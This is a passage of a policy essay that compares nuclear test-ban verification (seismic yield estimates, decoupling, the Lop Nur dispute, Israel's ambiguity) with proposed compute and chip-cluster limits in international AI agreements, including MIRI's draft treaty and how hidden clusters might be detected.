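| Anti-aircraft missiles | Reported and tolerated | Absent | Stayed |
| Medium-range missiles | Covered by "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" | Covered by "surface-to-surface missiles" | Left |
| IL-28 bombers | Not named, but possibly a "significant offensive capability" | Named | Left after a dispute |
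| Short-range Luna rockets | Ground-to-ground, but arguably not "offensive" | Covered by "surface-to-surface missiles" | Stayed |
| Soviet troops | Covered by "organized combat force" | Absent | Some stayed |

The bombers are the best argument that the list helped. On the September wording alone, Moscow could have argued that a few aircraft were not a "significant" capability, just as McNamara and Bundy had disagreed about the MiGs. After 23 October, Washington could point to the words "bomber aircraft" in a document it had published before the bargain. But it also had the quarantine, which put pressure on Moscow throughout the dispute. Kennedy ended the quarantine with effect from 20 November, as *United States. Proclamation 3504* (1963) notes, once Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the bombers. It is hard to know how far Kennedy would have got with the list alone.

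The proclamation's list covered the Luna rockets as well as the bombers, because it set no minimum range for surface-to-surface missiles. The Lunas stayed in Cuba anyway, probably because they could not reach the United States. Moscow considered them defensive because it had sent them to use against an invasion, and under Washington's test they were not an offensive threat to American territory. But they could have been the most dangerous weapons on the island for American troops landing on a Cuban beach, and a line about threats to American cities did not protect those troops.

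The Soviets far exceeded the limit on troops that the United States had publicly set. An organized Soviet combat force was the first item on Kennedy's list of 4 September, and by mid-October tens of thousands of Soviet soldiers had arrived. American intelligence had missed most of them, estimating fewer than 4,000 in September. By the time Kennedy drew up the October list, the missiles had become the issue, and a quarantine on weapons did not address soldiers who had already landed. Some of them remained after Kennedy lifted the quarantine.

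## Why do nuclear limits fall on tests, and what escapes them?

American intelligence missed most of the Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba in 1962, but it would almost certainly have detected a Soviet hydrogen bomb exploding in the atmosphere. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and one above ground also spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. This is probably why governments limited tests first, long before they could agree on how to count each other's warheads. Three treaties restrict testing, each in a different way.

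| Treaty | What it forbids | What outsiders have to establish | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | That a nuclear explosion took place there | Underground tests of any size |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | How large the explosion was | Smaller underground tests |
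| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Any nuclear explosion anywhere | That an explosion took place and was nuclear | Experiments without an explosive chain reaction, and bombs that nobody tests |

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted a complete ban from the start. They began negotiating one in Geneva in 1958, but the Soviet Union would not accept the verification procedures that the other two thought necessary, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. In 1963 the three governments settled for banning tests in places where they could detect each other's explosions without inspectors.

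The 1963 treaty allows underground tests only if they don't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. That clause is harder to apply than the rest of the treaty, because a sensitive instrument can detect debris in amounts too small to hurt anyone. The main distinction, between underground tests and all others, was easy to apply, and the three governments moved their tests underground without having to slow down. The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, many of them after 1963.

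In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries had tested much larger devices in the 1960s, and the limit was meant to stop them from developing new warheads that large. But nothing sets 150 kilotons apart from 140 or 160, and neither government could directly measure the yield of the other's tests.

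### Estimating a yield from far away

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and distant stations record their strength as a magnitude, m. Seismologists relate the magnitude to the yield, Y, with the formula

m = a + b·log₁₀(Y).

The constant b says how fast the magnitude rises with the yield, and a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. For part of the Semipalatinsk site, a is about 4.48 and b about 0.79. A 150-kiloton test there should therefore have a magnitude of about 6.20. To estimate an unknown yield, the analyst works backwards:

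Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

Small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. A magnitude of 5.96 would imply a yield of 75 kilotons, and 6.44 would imply 300. An error of 0.24 in either direction can therefore throw off the estimated yield by a factor of two, so a lawful test at the limit can look like a serious violation.

If 19 out of 20 estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, about one in five tests of exactly 150 kilotons would be estimated at more than 200 kilotons. A 200-kiloton test would be estimated at less than 150 equally often. A single high estimate is therefore weak evidence of a violation. If the errors are independent, averaging over 20 tests of the same size reduces the error from a factor of two to about 17 percent.

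Averaging does not reduce an error in a, because such an error shifts every estimate in the same direction. The value of a depends on geology. American seismologists knew it well for Nevada, where they had the yields of their own tests, but the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under the Soviet sites. Evernden and Marsh (1987), a geophysicist and a defence analyst, explained in *Physics Today* that this difference made magnitudes from the two countries not directly comparable. If a were 0.3 lower in Nevada than at the Soviet site of Semipalatinsk, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would estimate about 360 kilotons.

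Something like this seems to have happened when the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, based on estimates that corrected too little for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, found that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with compliance. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that arguments over Soviet cheating kept the treaty stuck in the Senate in those years.

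The two governments had expected some trouble like this. Under the 1974 treaty they agreed to test only at designated sites, to tell each other the density and water content of the rock there, and to give the yields of a few explosions so that the other side could calibrate its instruments. FAS notes in its online history that neither government had previously agreed to share data about its weapon tests.

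### "Slight, unintended breaches"

Even the engineers who build a bomb cannot predict its yield exactly. The Soviet Union raised this in spring 1974 and discussed it with the United States that autumn and again in spring 1976. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but would still be a cause for concern, and either government could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

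This was a sensible arrangement for two governments that both meant to comply. Suppose a country conducts 20 large tests a year and their yields vary around the planned yield with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If it aims for the limit of 150 kilotons, half its tests will exceed it. If it aims for 130 kilotons, it should still expect about one breach a year.

But the understanding made the limit less exact. The two governments had to judge whether a breach was slight and whether it was intended, and foreign seismologists could not establish either with much confidence. A government that wanted to cheat could have tested at 165 kilotons twice a year and called both tests mistakes. The response was at least proportionate, since requesting consultations is a small enough step to take over a small breach.

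Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit while the treaty awaited ratification, which came in 1990. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory, and in June 1990 they agreed on new procedures. For planned tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the site. Above 50 kilotons, it could also estimate the yield by measuring how fast the shock wave spread through the nearby rock, which avoids most of the uncertainty about geology between the test and a distant station. The Senate then consented unanimously, ending what van der Vink and Paine call in *Science & Global Security* a debate of nearly a decade.

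The Soviet Union seems to have kept to the 150-kiloton limit for 14 years without a treaty in force, which counts against the view that numerical thresholds do not hold. But the limit wasn't a red line, because neither government had threatened a severe response to a test of 160 kilotons. Each could keep testing most of what it wanted, so the number was good enough for two countries with little to gain from cheating. It also gave American opponents of arms control years of plausible evidence that the Soviets were cheating.

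### From small yields to zero

Under a complete ban, a test is a violation whether its yield was one kiloton or four, so analysts don't need to determine the exact yield. When governments returned to the idea in the 1990s, the nuclear powers disagreed about what "complete" should mean. American officials wanted to permit explosions equal to about four pounds of TNT, Russia wanted to permit larger ones, and France wanted a limit of a hundred tons or more. In August 1995 France and then the United States endorsed a ban on explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers later agreed.

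Each of the small limits had some technical argument behind it, but zero stood out from them all, like Schelling's "no gas". Any higher limit would also have let the nuclear powers go on testing while everybody else gave up the right to start. Other countries had limited influence. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the five official nuclear powers making deals among themselves on scope and verification, while states without nuclear weapons still hoped to influence the preamble.

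The negotiators took the wording of the ban largely from the 1963 treaty, as FAS's *Article I* points out, and extended it to every environment. Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban does not define a nuclear explosion, but the negotiators shared an understanding that it covers any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

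In a chain reaction, splitting one atom releases neutrons that split others. Let k be the average number of further splits each split causes. If k is 0.99, a single split leads to about 100 in all before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, the number of splits per generation grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 generations, and it keeps growing until the material heats up and flies apart. A subcritical experiment, in which k stays below 1, is lawful even if it uses real plutonium and high explosives.

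So "zero" refers to a point on a scale, but there is a physical reason for choosing it, since a chain reaction grows when k is above 1 and dies out when k is below 1. But people outside the test chamber cannot see k. In a hydronuclear experiment, k rises slightly above 1 for a tiny fraction of a second, and the nuclear energy released may be far less than the energy of the chemical explosive that compressed the plutonium. Such an experiment breaks the ban, but from a distance it looks like a lawful one or goes undetected.

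How much this matters depends on what a country can learn from such small tests. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang cites, a hydronuclear experiment could help with safety, settle some questions about computer models and validate some simple bomb designs. Tests below 100 tons could also help develop low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could improve its designs for implosion, which sets off a bomb by squeezing its core, and check that a compact weapon works. Experienced nuclear powers learn more from tiny tests than beginners do, so the part of the ban that is hardest to verify mostly concerns states that already have bombs.

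### The signal from Lop Nur

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide monitoring system, which had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 by February 2026. They detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

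Floyd issued the statement on 6 February, the same day that Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. DiNanno also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged it had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty.

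China called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the country's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The lack of a detection is weaker evidence than the ambassador suggested, because the system is not designed to identify explosions as small as the one DiNanno had described.

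Eleven days later, after another American official had given the exact time and a magnitude of 2.75, Floyd (2026) said in a second statement that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. His coordinates place them about 60 kilometres apart, in the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

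A rough calculation shows why the signal is such weak evidence. The formula for Semipalatinsk gives a yield of about 6.5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, though seismologists derived it from much larger explosions in different rock. According to the 2012 study, decoupling reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock like that at Lop Nur, and once did so by a factor of 70 in a salt dome. With decoupling, the true yield could have been 130 to 260 tonnes, which fits the American account. But the signal would also fit a chemical blast of a few tonnes without decoupling, or a small earthquake.

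Independent analyses were also inconclusive. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found a pattern of waves that can indicate an explosion but can also come from an earthquake, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the waves. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test on that day in satellite images. The American government may have secret evidence, but the public evidence doesn't justify a confident verdict.

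Inspectors on the ground might settle such a case if they arrived soon enough. Under the 1996 treaty, a member can ask for an inspection, which the CTBTO's executive council has to approve. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the CTBTO rehearsed one in Namibia in October and November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. But it cannot carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have never ratified it, and Russia has revoked its ratification. The eight include both the United States, which made the accusation, and China, which it accused, so both have helped to block the best way to check it.

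The United States is meanwhile trying to get better at recognising low-yield nuclear explosions. As part of this work, the NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 (NNSA, 2026). The blast imitated a decoupled test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Better instruments would lower the detection limit, perhaps by a lot at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with old ones. Tests below some yield could still escape detection.

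### Could the moratorium survive an accusation?

The nuclear powers currently refrain from testing by choice. The United States has observed a moratorium since 1992, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) quotes Floyd's count of more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. Governments had reasons to stop besides the treaty, including the end of the Cold War and better computer models. The record is still impressive for a treaty that has never legally taken effect, though 179 states have ratified it.

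On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. It was not clear what he had ordered. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, observed that he had addressed the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests warheads. They noted that it does so constantly, without nuclear explosions. People disagreed about whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clear this up.

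If "equal" means equal to what Washington believes the others are doing in secret, the dispute about tiny yields could end the moratorium on large ones, even if no government wants to return to tests of many kilotons. If Washington thinks its rivals have carried out hydronuclear experiments, it might do the same and say it was only matching them. Its rivals, who deny having done anything, would see an American breach.

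Russia has said it will not test unless the United States does. In November 2026 its representative in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, promised "adequate and proportional countermeasures" if the United States or anyone else tested, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Floyd warned of a "domino effect" the same week, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. By then none of the five official nuclear powers had openly resumed nuclear explosions. They are held back by a threat much like the one that kept gas off the battlefield, since each expects the others to do whatever it does. This threat works well against an explosion that every seismic station records, but if only one side believes a test took place, it could trigger the testing it is supposed to prevent.

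Even if the hidden tests happened, the ban would still have some value. DiNanno argued that China used decoupling because it recognised that the tests violated its commitments. A country that has to hide its tests must keep them small, dig a cavity for each and guess how well the cavity will muffle the explosion, which limits what it can learn even if it goes unpunished.

### What counts as "introducing" a nuclear weapon

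A government can avoid all these problems by building a bomb and not testing it. Israel is the clearest example. In the 1960s its leaders promised that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, while the two governments were negotiating the sale of 50 Phantom fighter-bombers, American officials asked what "introduce" meant.

Declassified American minutes record an argument between Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, and Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, over Israel's promise not to introduce nuclear weapons. Warnke thought that a country introduced them by having them on its territory, so even a secret bomb would break the promise. Rabin held that a device did not count as a nuclear weapon if nobody had tested it or made its existence public. By his definition, Israel could keep its promise while building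 as many untested, undisclosed bombs as it liked.

Washington eventually accepted something close to Rabin's definition. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) cites the historian Avner Cohen's account of the understandings President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached in 1969, under which the United States would tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel did not publicly acknowledge it. The United States kept sending Israel aid and advanced weapons, even as Congress tightened its nonproliferation laws.

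In Israel's case, the United States had its own reasons for preferring an incomplete red line, even though it was the enforcer. If Israel had tested a nuclear weapon, Washington would have had to choose between punishing an ally and admitting that it made exceptions. Egypt also found the silence convenient for some years, and largely accepted Israel's official position until after the 1973 war. A test would have forced both governments to respond to what they could otherwise treat as a rumour.

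India did the opposite in May 1974, when it exploded a plutonium device under the desert in Rajasthan and called the explosion peaceful. The 1963 treaty, which India had joined, permitted underground explosions. Both superpowers had explored using nuclear devices to dig canals or release natural gas, so the idea of a peaceful explosion was less odd then than it sounds now. But a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a town, and an observer with a seismometer cannot tell what its owner intends. Like Schelling's child at the lake, India had crossed a visible line and described the act as innocent.

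The superpowers dealt with the same ambiguity by ignoring an explosion's purpose. Two years later, a companion agreement put the same 150-kiloton limit on individual peaceful explosions as on weapon tests, according to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American government summary from 1976. The United States waited until this agreement was ready before seeking to ratify the limit on weapon tests, which it considered incomplete on its own. The 1996 treaty bans peaceful explosions altogether.

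Pakistan and South Africa are harder to classify. Many scholars think Pakistan had nuclear weapons by about 1990, eight years before it tested any. Hymans and Gratias disagree. They cite former president Pervez Musharraf, who said that Pakistan had no operational weapons until about a year after its May 1998 tests. They also quote the physicist Samar Mubarakmand, who said that Pakistan needed tests to validate its design. He thought that if its scientists had been confident in what they had, Pakistan would have taken the same position as Israel.

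South Africa built a few bombs, later gave them up, and never announced a test. Hymans and Gratias point to circumstantial evidence that it carried out a secret test in 1979, before it built its stockpile. If so, South Africa belongs with the states that tested first, but the world learned very little from its test.

### Does a test or a stock of material make a nuclear state?

Hymans and Gratias compare two ways of deciding when a country has become a nuclear power: whether it has tested a bomb, and whether it has the "significant quantity" of material that Netanyahu's line is based on, about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. They prefer the test, both in general and for Iran.

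Part of their argument is that a government that wants the bomb for deterrence needs others to believe it works, and a test is the best proof. A test also gives outsiders hard data. Estimating secret stockpiles requires guesswork, and American intelligence has often guessed badly, as it did over Iraq. An enforcer that treats fissile material as equivalent to a bomb also encourages bluffing, because a country can then gain influence from a weapon it doesn't have.

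Hymans and Gratias also argue that the step from material to weapon is hard. American officials had credited North Korea with working bombs since the early 1990s, but its poor first test in 2006 suggested that it had not had them. The obstacles can be political as well as technical. Japan has separated enough plutonium for thousands of bombs, but they regard it as securely non-nuclear because its institutions would make it very difficult to decide quickly to use that material in weapons.

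Some favor counting material instead because inspectors can measure a stock of uranium but can easily miss work on a weapon. Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense, asked how anyone would verify that a country at the threshold had not assembled a weapon. A rule that relied on tests would also have missed Israel's arsenal. Supporters of counting material accept the risk of acting too early because they think it is worse to discover a weapon too late.

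Iran's former atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, gave them some support in a 2024 interview quoted by Levite and Dalton. He compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had already made parts such as the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose. A country in that position has done much of the work that Hymans and Gratias describe as difficult, without crossing a line drawn at a test.

The historical record supports using tests as a measure, though less clearly than Hymans and Gratias suggest. They count ten states that have had nuclear weapons and say that only Israel almost certainly fielded them without testing first. If they are wrong about Pakistan and South Africa, three of the ten are exceptions. Any such list would also miss a country that built a few bombs, tested none and kept the secret, as it would have missed Israel if Israel's secret had not leaked.

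Hymans and Gratias attribute Israel's case to unusual conditions. The Holocaust had left Israelis deeply divided about the bomb, and strong state institutions kept the matter out of politics. The United States cooperated, no neighbour had a bomb that Israel needed to deter openly, and Israeli scientists may have had data from French tests. They argue that none of this applied to Iran, where rival factions competed to take credit for nuclear progress. They also collected data on Iran's ballistic missiles and found that the country regularly tested new types before putting them into service.

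The missile data are useful, but Iran could test a missile without expecting a war over it. An enforcer that announces it will attack after a nuclear test gives the target a strong reason not to test. Testing may therefore be a worse sign of whether a country has become a nuclear power when it would trigger an attack than when little depends on it. Pakistan's behaviour fits this worry, because it didn't test until India had, when not testing had become harder to justify at home and a test was easier to defend abroad.

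Hymans and Gratias also wrote that the monitoring network essentially rules out a secret first test. The dispute over Lop Nur does not refute them, because a new nuclear state would normally want a test of several kilotons, well above the 500-tonne level. It would also find it hard to build a cavity for an explosion whose size it could not predict. Detecting the preparations in time to stop a test is less certain. Gates thought American intelligence would clearly notice Iran preparing for one, but it missed India's preparations in 1998.

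An enforcer might have some time to act after a country's first nuclear test if the country still has work to do on its weapons. India needed several months of engineering and another missile test after May 1998 before it was confident in its weapons, and on Musharraf's account Pakistan needed about a year. In such cases, critics who compared Obama's red line to closing the barn door after the horses had left are too pessimistic. But the enforcer would have to attack without knowing whether the country had a second bomb, and whether that one was ready to use.

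## Do hardware and training runs offer discrete acts for a line on AI?

Nuclear limits could apply to tests because a test is a single event that other countries can often detect. AI development has few such events. The usual measures of progress rise in small steps, and lawmakers have so far set limits as numbers on one of those measures. A rule that requires developers to register large groups of chips, give notice of training runs and admit inspectors comes closer to a line between distinct acts. It still needs a number to define "large", but a developer gains less by staying just under that number than by staying just under one that triggers a ban.

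Epoch AI, a research institute, rates models on a capabilities index that combines many tests. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and the highest score has since risen by about 14 points a year. Between then and June 2026, thirteen models held the record. The first step, from o1-mini to o1, added 6 points, and the largest later step added about 3.

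The scores are also too uncertain to separate one step from the next. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with a 90 percent interval of about 159 to 165. The interval for the previous record-holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, was about 156 to 161. Two governments that tested the same AI model separately could easily disagree about whether it had passed 160. Each would then be unsure whether the other would act, as in Hoffman and colleagues' model.

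Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, grows steadily too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, or about 14 percent a month. In a separate study of trends to 2030, Epoch AI examined whether shortages of chips, power or data might stop this growth and judged that developers could probably overcome each one. Compute is therefore unlikely to reach a natural stopping point soon.

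### Where acts occur

Few companies are involved in making the chips for frontier AI systems, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in them, most in two or three plants. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that these plants need. To build a frontier system, an operator buys thousands of chips and connects them in a data centre.

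The developer uses the data centre for experiments, then for a pre-training run, in which the model learns patterns from a huge amount of text and other data. The developer then post-trains the model to make it better at particular tasks, such as reasoning or writing software, and can continue post-training after release.

Opening a plant, exporting a shipment of chips, switching on a data centre and starting a training run all either happen or don't, but the later ones are harder to tell apart from ordinary business. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A run can also be spread over more than one place. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.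 Post-training has no obvious end, since a developer can always do a little more.

### What escapes a limit on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Crossing either threshold brings duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but no ban, so neither is a red line. A red line set at such a number would have the same weaknesses as these thresholds.

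Suppose a treaty bans training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and six months later trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is now 1.2 × 10^26, but if the treaty counts each run separately, neither run broke the limit. The treaty could count them together, as the European and Californian laws do. Inspectors would then have to keep a running total for every model, and the developer would cross the limit partway through routine post-training.

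Even a perfect count of compute would miss improvements in training methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance, though it warns that this figure is rough and varies with the test. A model that would once have needed nine times the treaty's limit for pre-training and 0.09 of the limit for post-training would now need 0.9 and 0.09, for a total of 0.99. A developer could therefore build an equally capable model without breaking the treaty.

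A ban on exceeding GPT-4.5's training compute would probably have allowed GPT-5. According to Epoch, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but it scored 150 on the capabilities index, compared with about 138 for GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models.

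Timing partly explains this. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had not yet learned to use the new techniques on its largest models, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more compute again. More compute still tends to give a better model when the methods are the same, but methods improve. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so after two years a limit of 10^26 would permit capabilities that had originally required 9 × 10^26.

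Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that chips report their use directly to an international agency, which could keep lowering the legal limit on computation as algorithms improved. That would keep the limit closer to the level that is dangerous, but the agency would have to defend each new limit against developers who had planned for the old one.

The total compute used to train a model is open to dispute. Developers sometimes use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger. Governments could settle this with a counting rule, as SALT II did for warheads, but they would need a rule for every new technique.

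### MIRI's lines on chips and clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants to draw lines much earlier. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) responds to a proposal that the United States and China threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. One of the proposal's authors had suggested a line at fully automated AI research. MIRI objected that this would leave almost no time to respond, and that a rival could use salami tactics to approach the line in small steps.

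According to MIRI, a line should be complete, verifiable and precise, conditions close to Altman and Miller's. To meet them, MIRI suggested looking at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's governance team, turned this into a draft treaty seven months later. The treaty measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

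| Activity | Where the rule begins | What the rule says |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | Any plant that makes them | Accept monitoring or stop production |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declare them and keep them where inspectors can monitor them |
| Training a new model | Above 10^22 operations | Report the run and wait for approval |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
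| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft agreement limits compute, even though limiting capability would be better in principle. A developer can estimate the compute before a training run begins, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it.

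The draft also lets other states presume that a developer who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Like START's counting rules, this replaces a fact that outsiders can't establish with one that they might. They would have to prove only that the training run was too large and unauthorised, not that the model was dangerous.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. It is a poor example because the limit was clear, yet the United States still spent years accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding it. A cap on compute would work better only if inspectors could measure a training run more accurately than seismologists could measure an explosion.

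### Does the number inside a duty matter less?

A developer who obeys a ban on training above 10^24 operations gives up every larger model, so it has good reason to train at 9.9 × 10^23 and to argue about how inspectors count operations. But the owner of 17 chips can declare them and keep using them for permitted work. Because owners give up so little by declaring their chips, a large undeclared cluster suggests that its owner is hiding something.

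The important cases would also tend to be far from the limit. If American and Chinese inspectors found 10,000 undeclared chips in a converted aluminium smelter, the cluster would be more than 600 times the limit of 16. An error of a few hundred chips would not matter, and each government could be confident that the other had also counted more than 16.

The size of the limit matters more if an owner can divide chips among sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would hold 1,600 chips, and none would have to register. If they could work together as well as chips in one building, they would reach 10^24 operations in about a week, while a single site would need two years. In practice, slow connections between the sites would make the work take longer. The draft forbids networking small groups of chips to get round the limit, and treats chips as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25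 gigabits per second. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips at each site and find out whether distant sites were working together.

A university laboratory with 17 undeclared chips would be in breach too, but no government would start a crisis over it. If enforcers did nothing, others might conclude that they could ignore the register. A small fine would probably be enough, much as consultations were a suitable response to a test slightly over 150 kilotons. Enforcers should reserve the severe threat for clusters too large to have been left undeclared by mistake.

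The rule on notice is clearer. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the developer must hand over its code, show its data to the treaty's technical staff and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A run of that size without both approvals is a violation, and nobody has to judge how capable the model will be. But a developer might split a large run into several small ones, so inspectors would still have to decide what counts as one run.

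Refusing an inspection depends least on a number, but it can still be a matter of degree, because a government can let inspectors in a week late or show them only half the building. The draft gives a government five days to answer an inquiry about its compliance, which at least makes failing to answer by the deadline a recognisable act.

A larger problem with short-notice inspections is that the treaty's executive council has to approve them. The council's first members are the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. As drafted, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites without turning an inspector away. If inspections went ahead unless the council voted against them, as with the return of sanctions under the 2015 agreement with Iran, the suspected country would have to refuse openly.

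### What outsiders could detect

The estimates below assume H100 chips running at half their maximum speed. They come from Scher and colleagues, whose views on detection are informed judgements, not trial results.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easily others could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easily |
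| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably not reliably |

Large data centres are easy to find mainly because they need so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines, and often the waste heat. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary office. Governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and undercover purchases to find clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the treaty's first day and allow until the second year to register those of 16.

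A secret cluster could also use chips that never appeared in the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 gathered in one place could exceed the training limit in an afternoon, though a site that size would be hard to hide.

The table also shows why starting to look once a run had begun would be too late. The clusters that are easiest to find are also the fastest, and satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A red line drawn at unapproved training runs would depend on having inspectors or instruments already inside the data centre.

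Inspectors could require slower cables in data centres that only serve users, because with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. They could also ask an operator to declare its computations, then repeat a sample to see whether the results match. Future chips might record their own use. Scher and colleagues cited an earlier study's estimate that such chips would need two to five years of development before they could resist tampering by a capable state, and knew of no significant progress since.

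Hardware is easier to inspect than AI models. Fujimoto and Benz point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting a harmful AI model before it does harm. But chips, cables and power lines are physical, so inspectors from two hostile governments could at least agree on how many there are.

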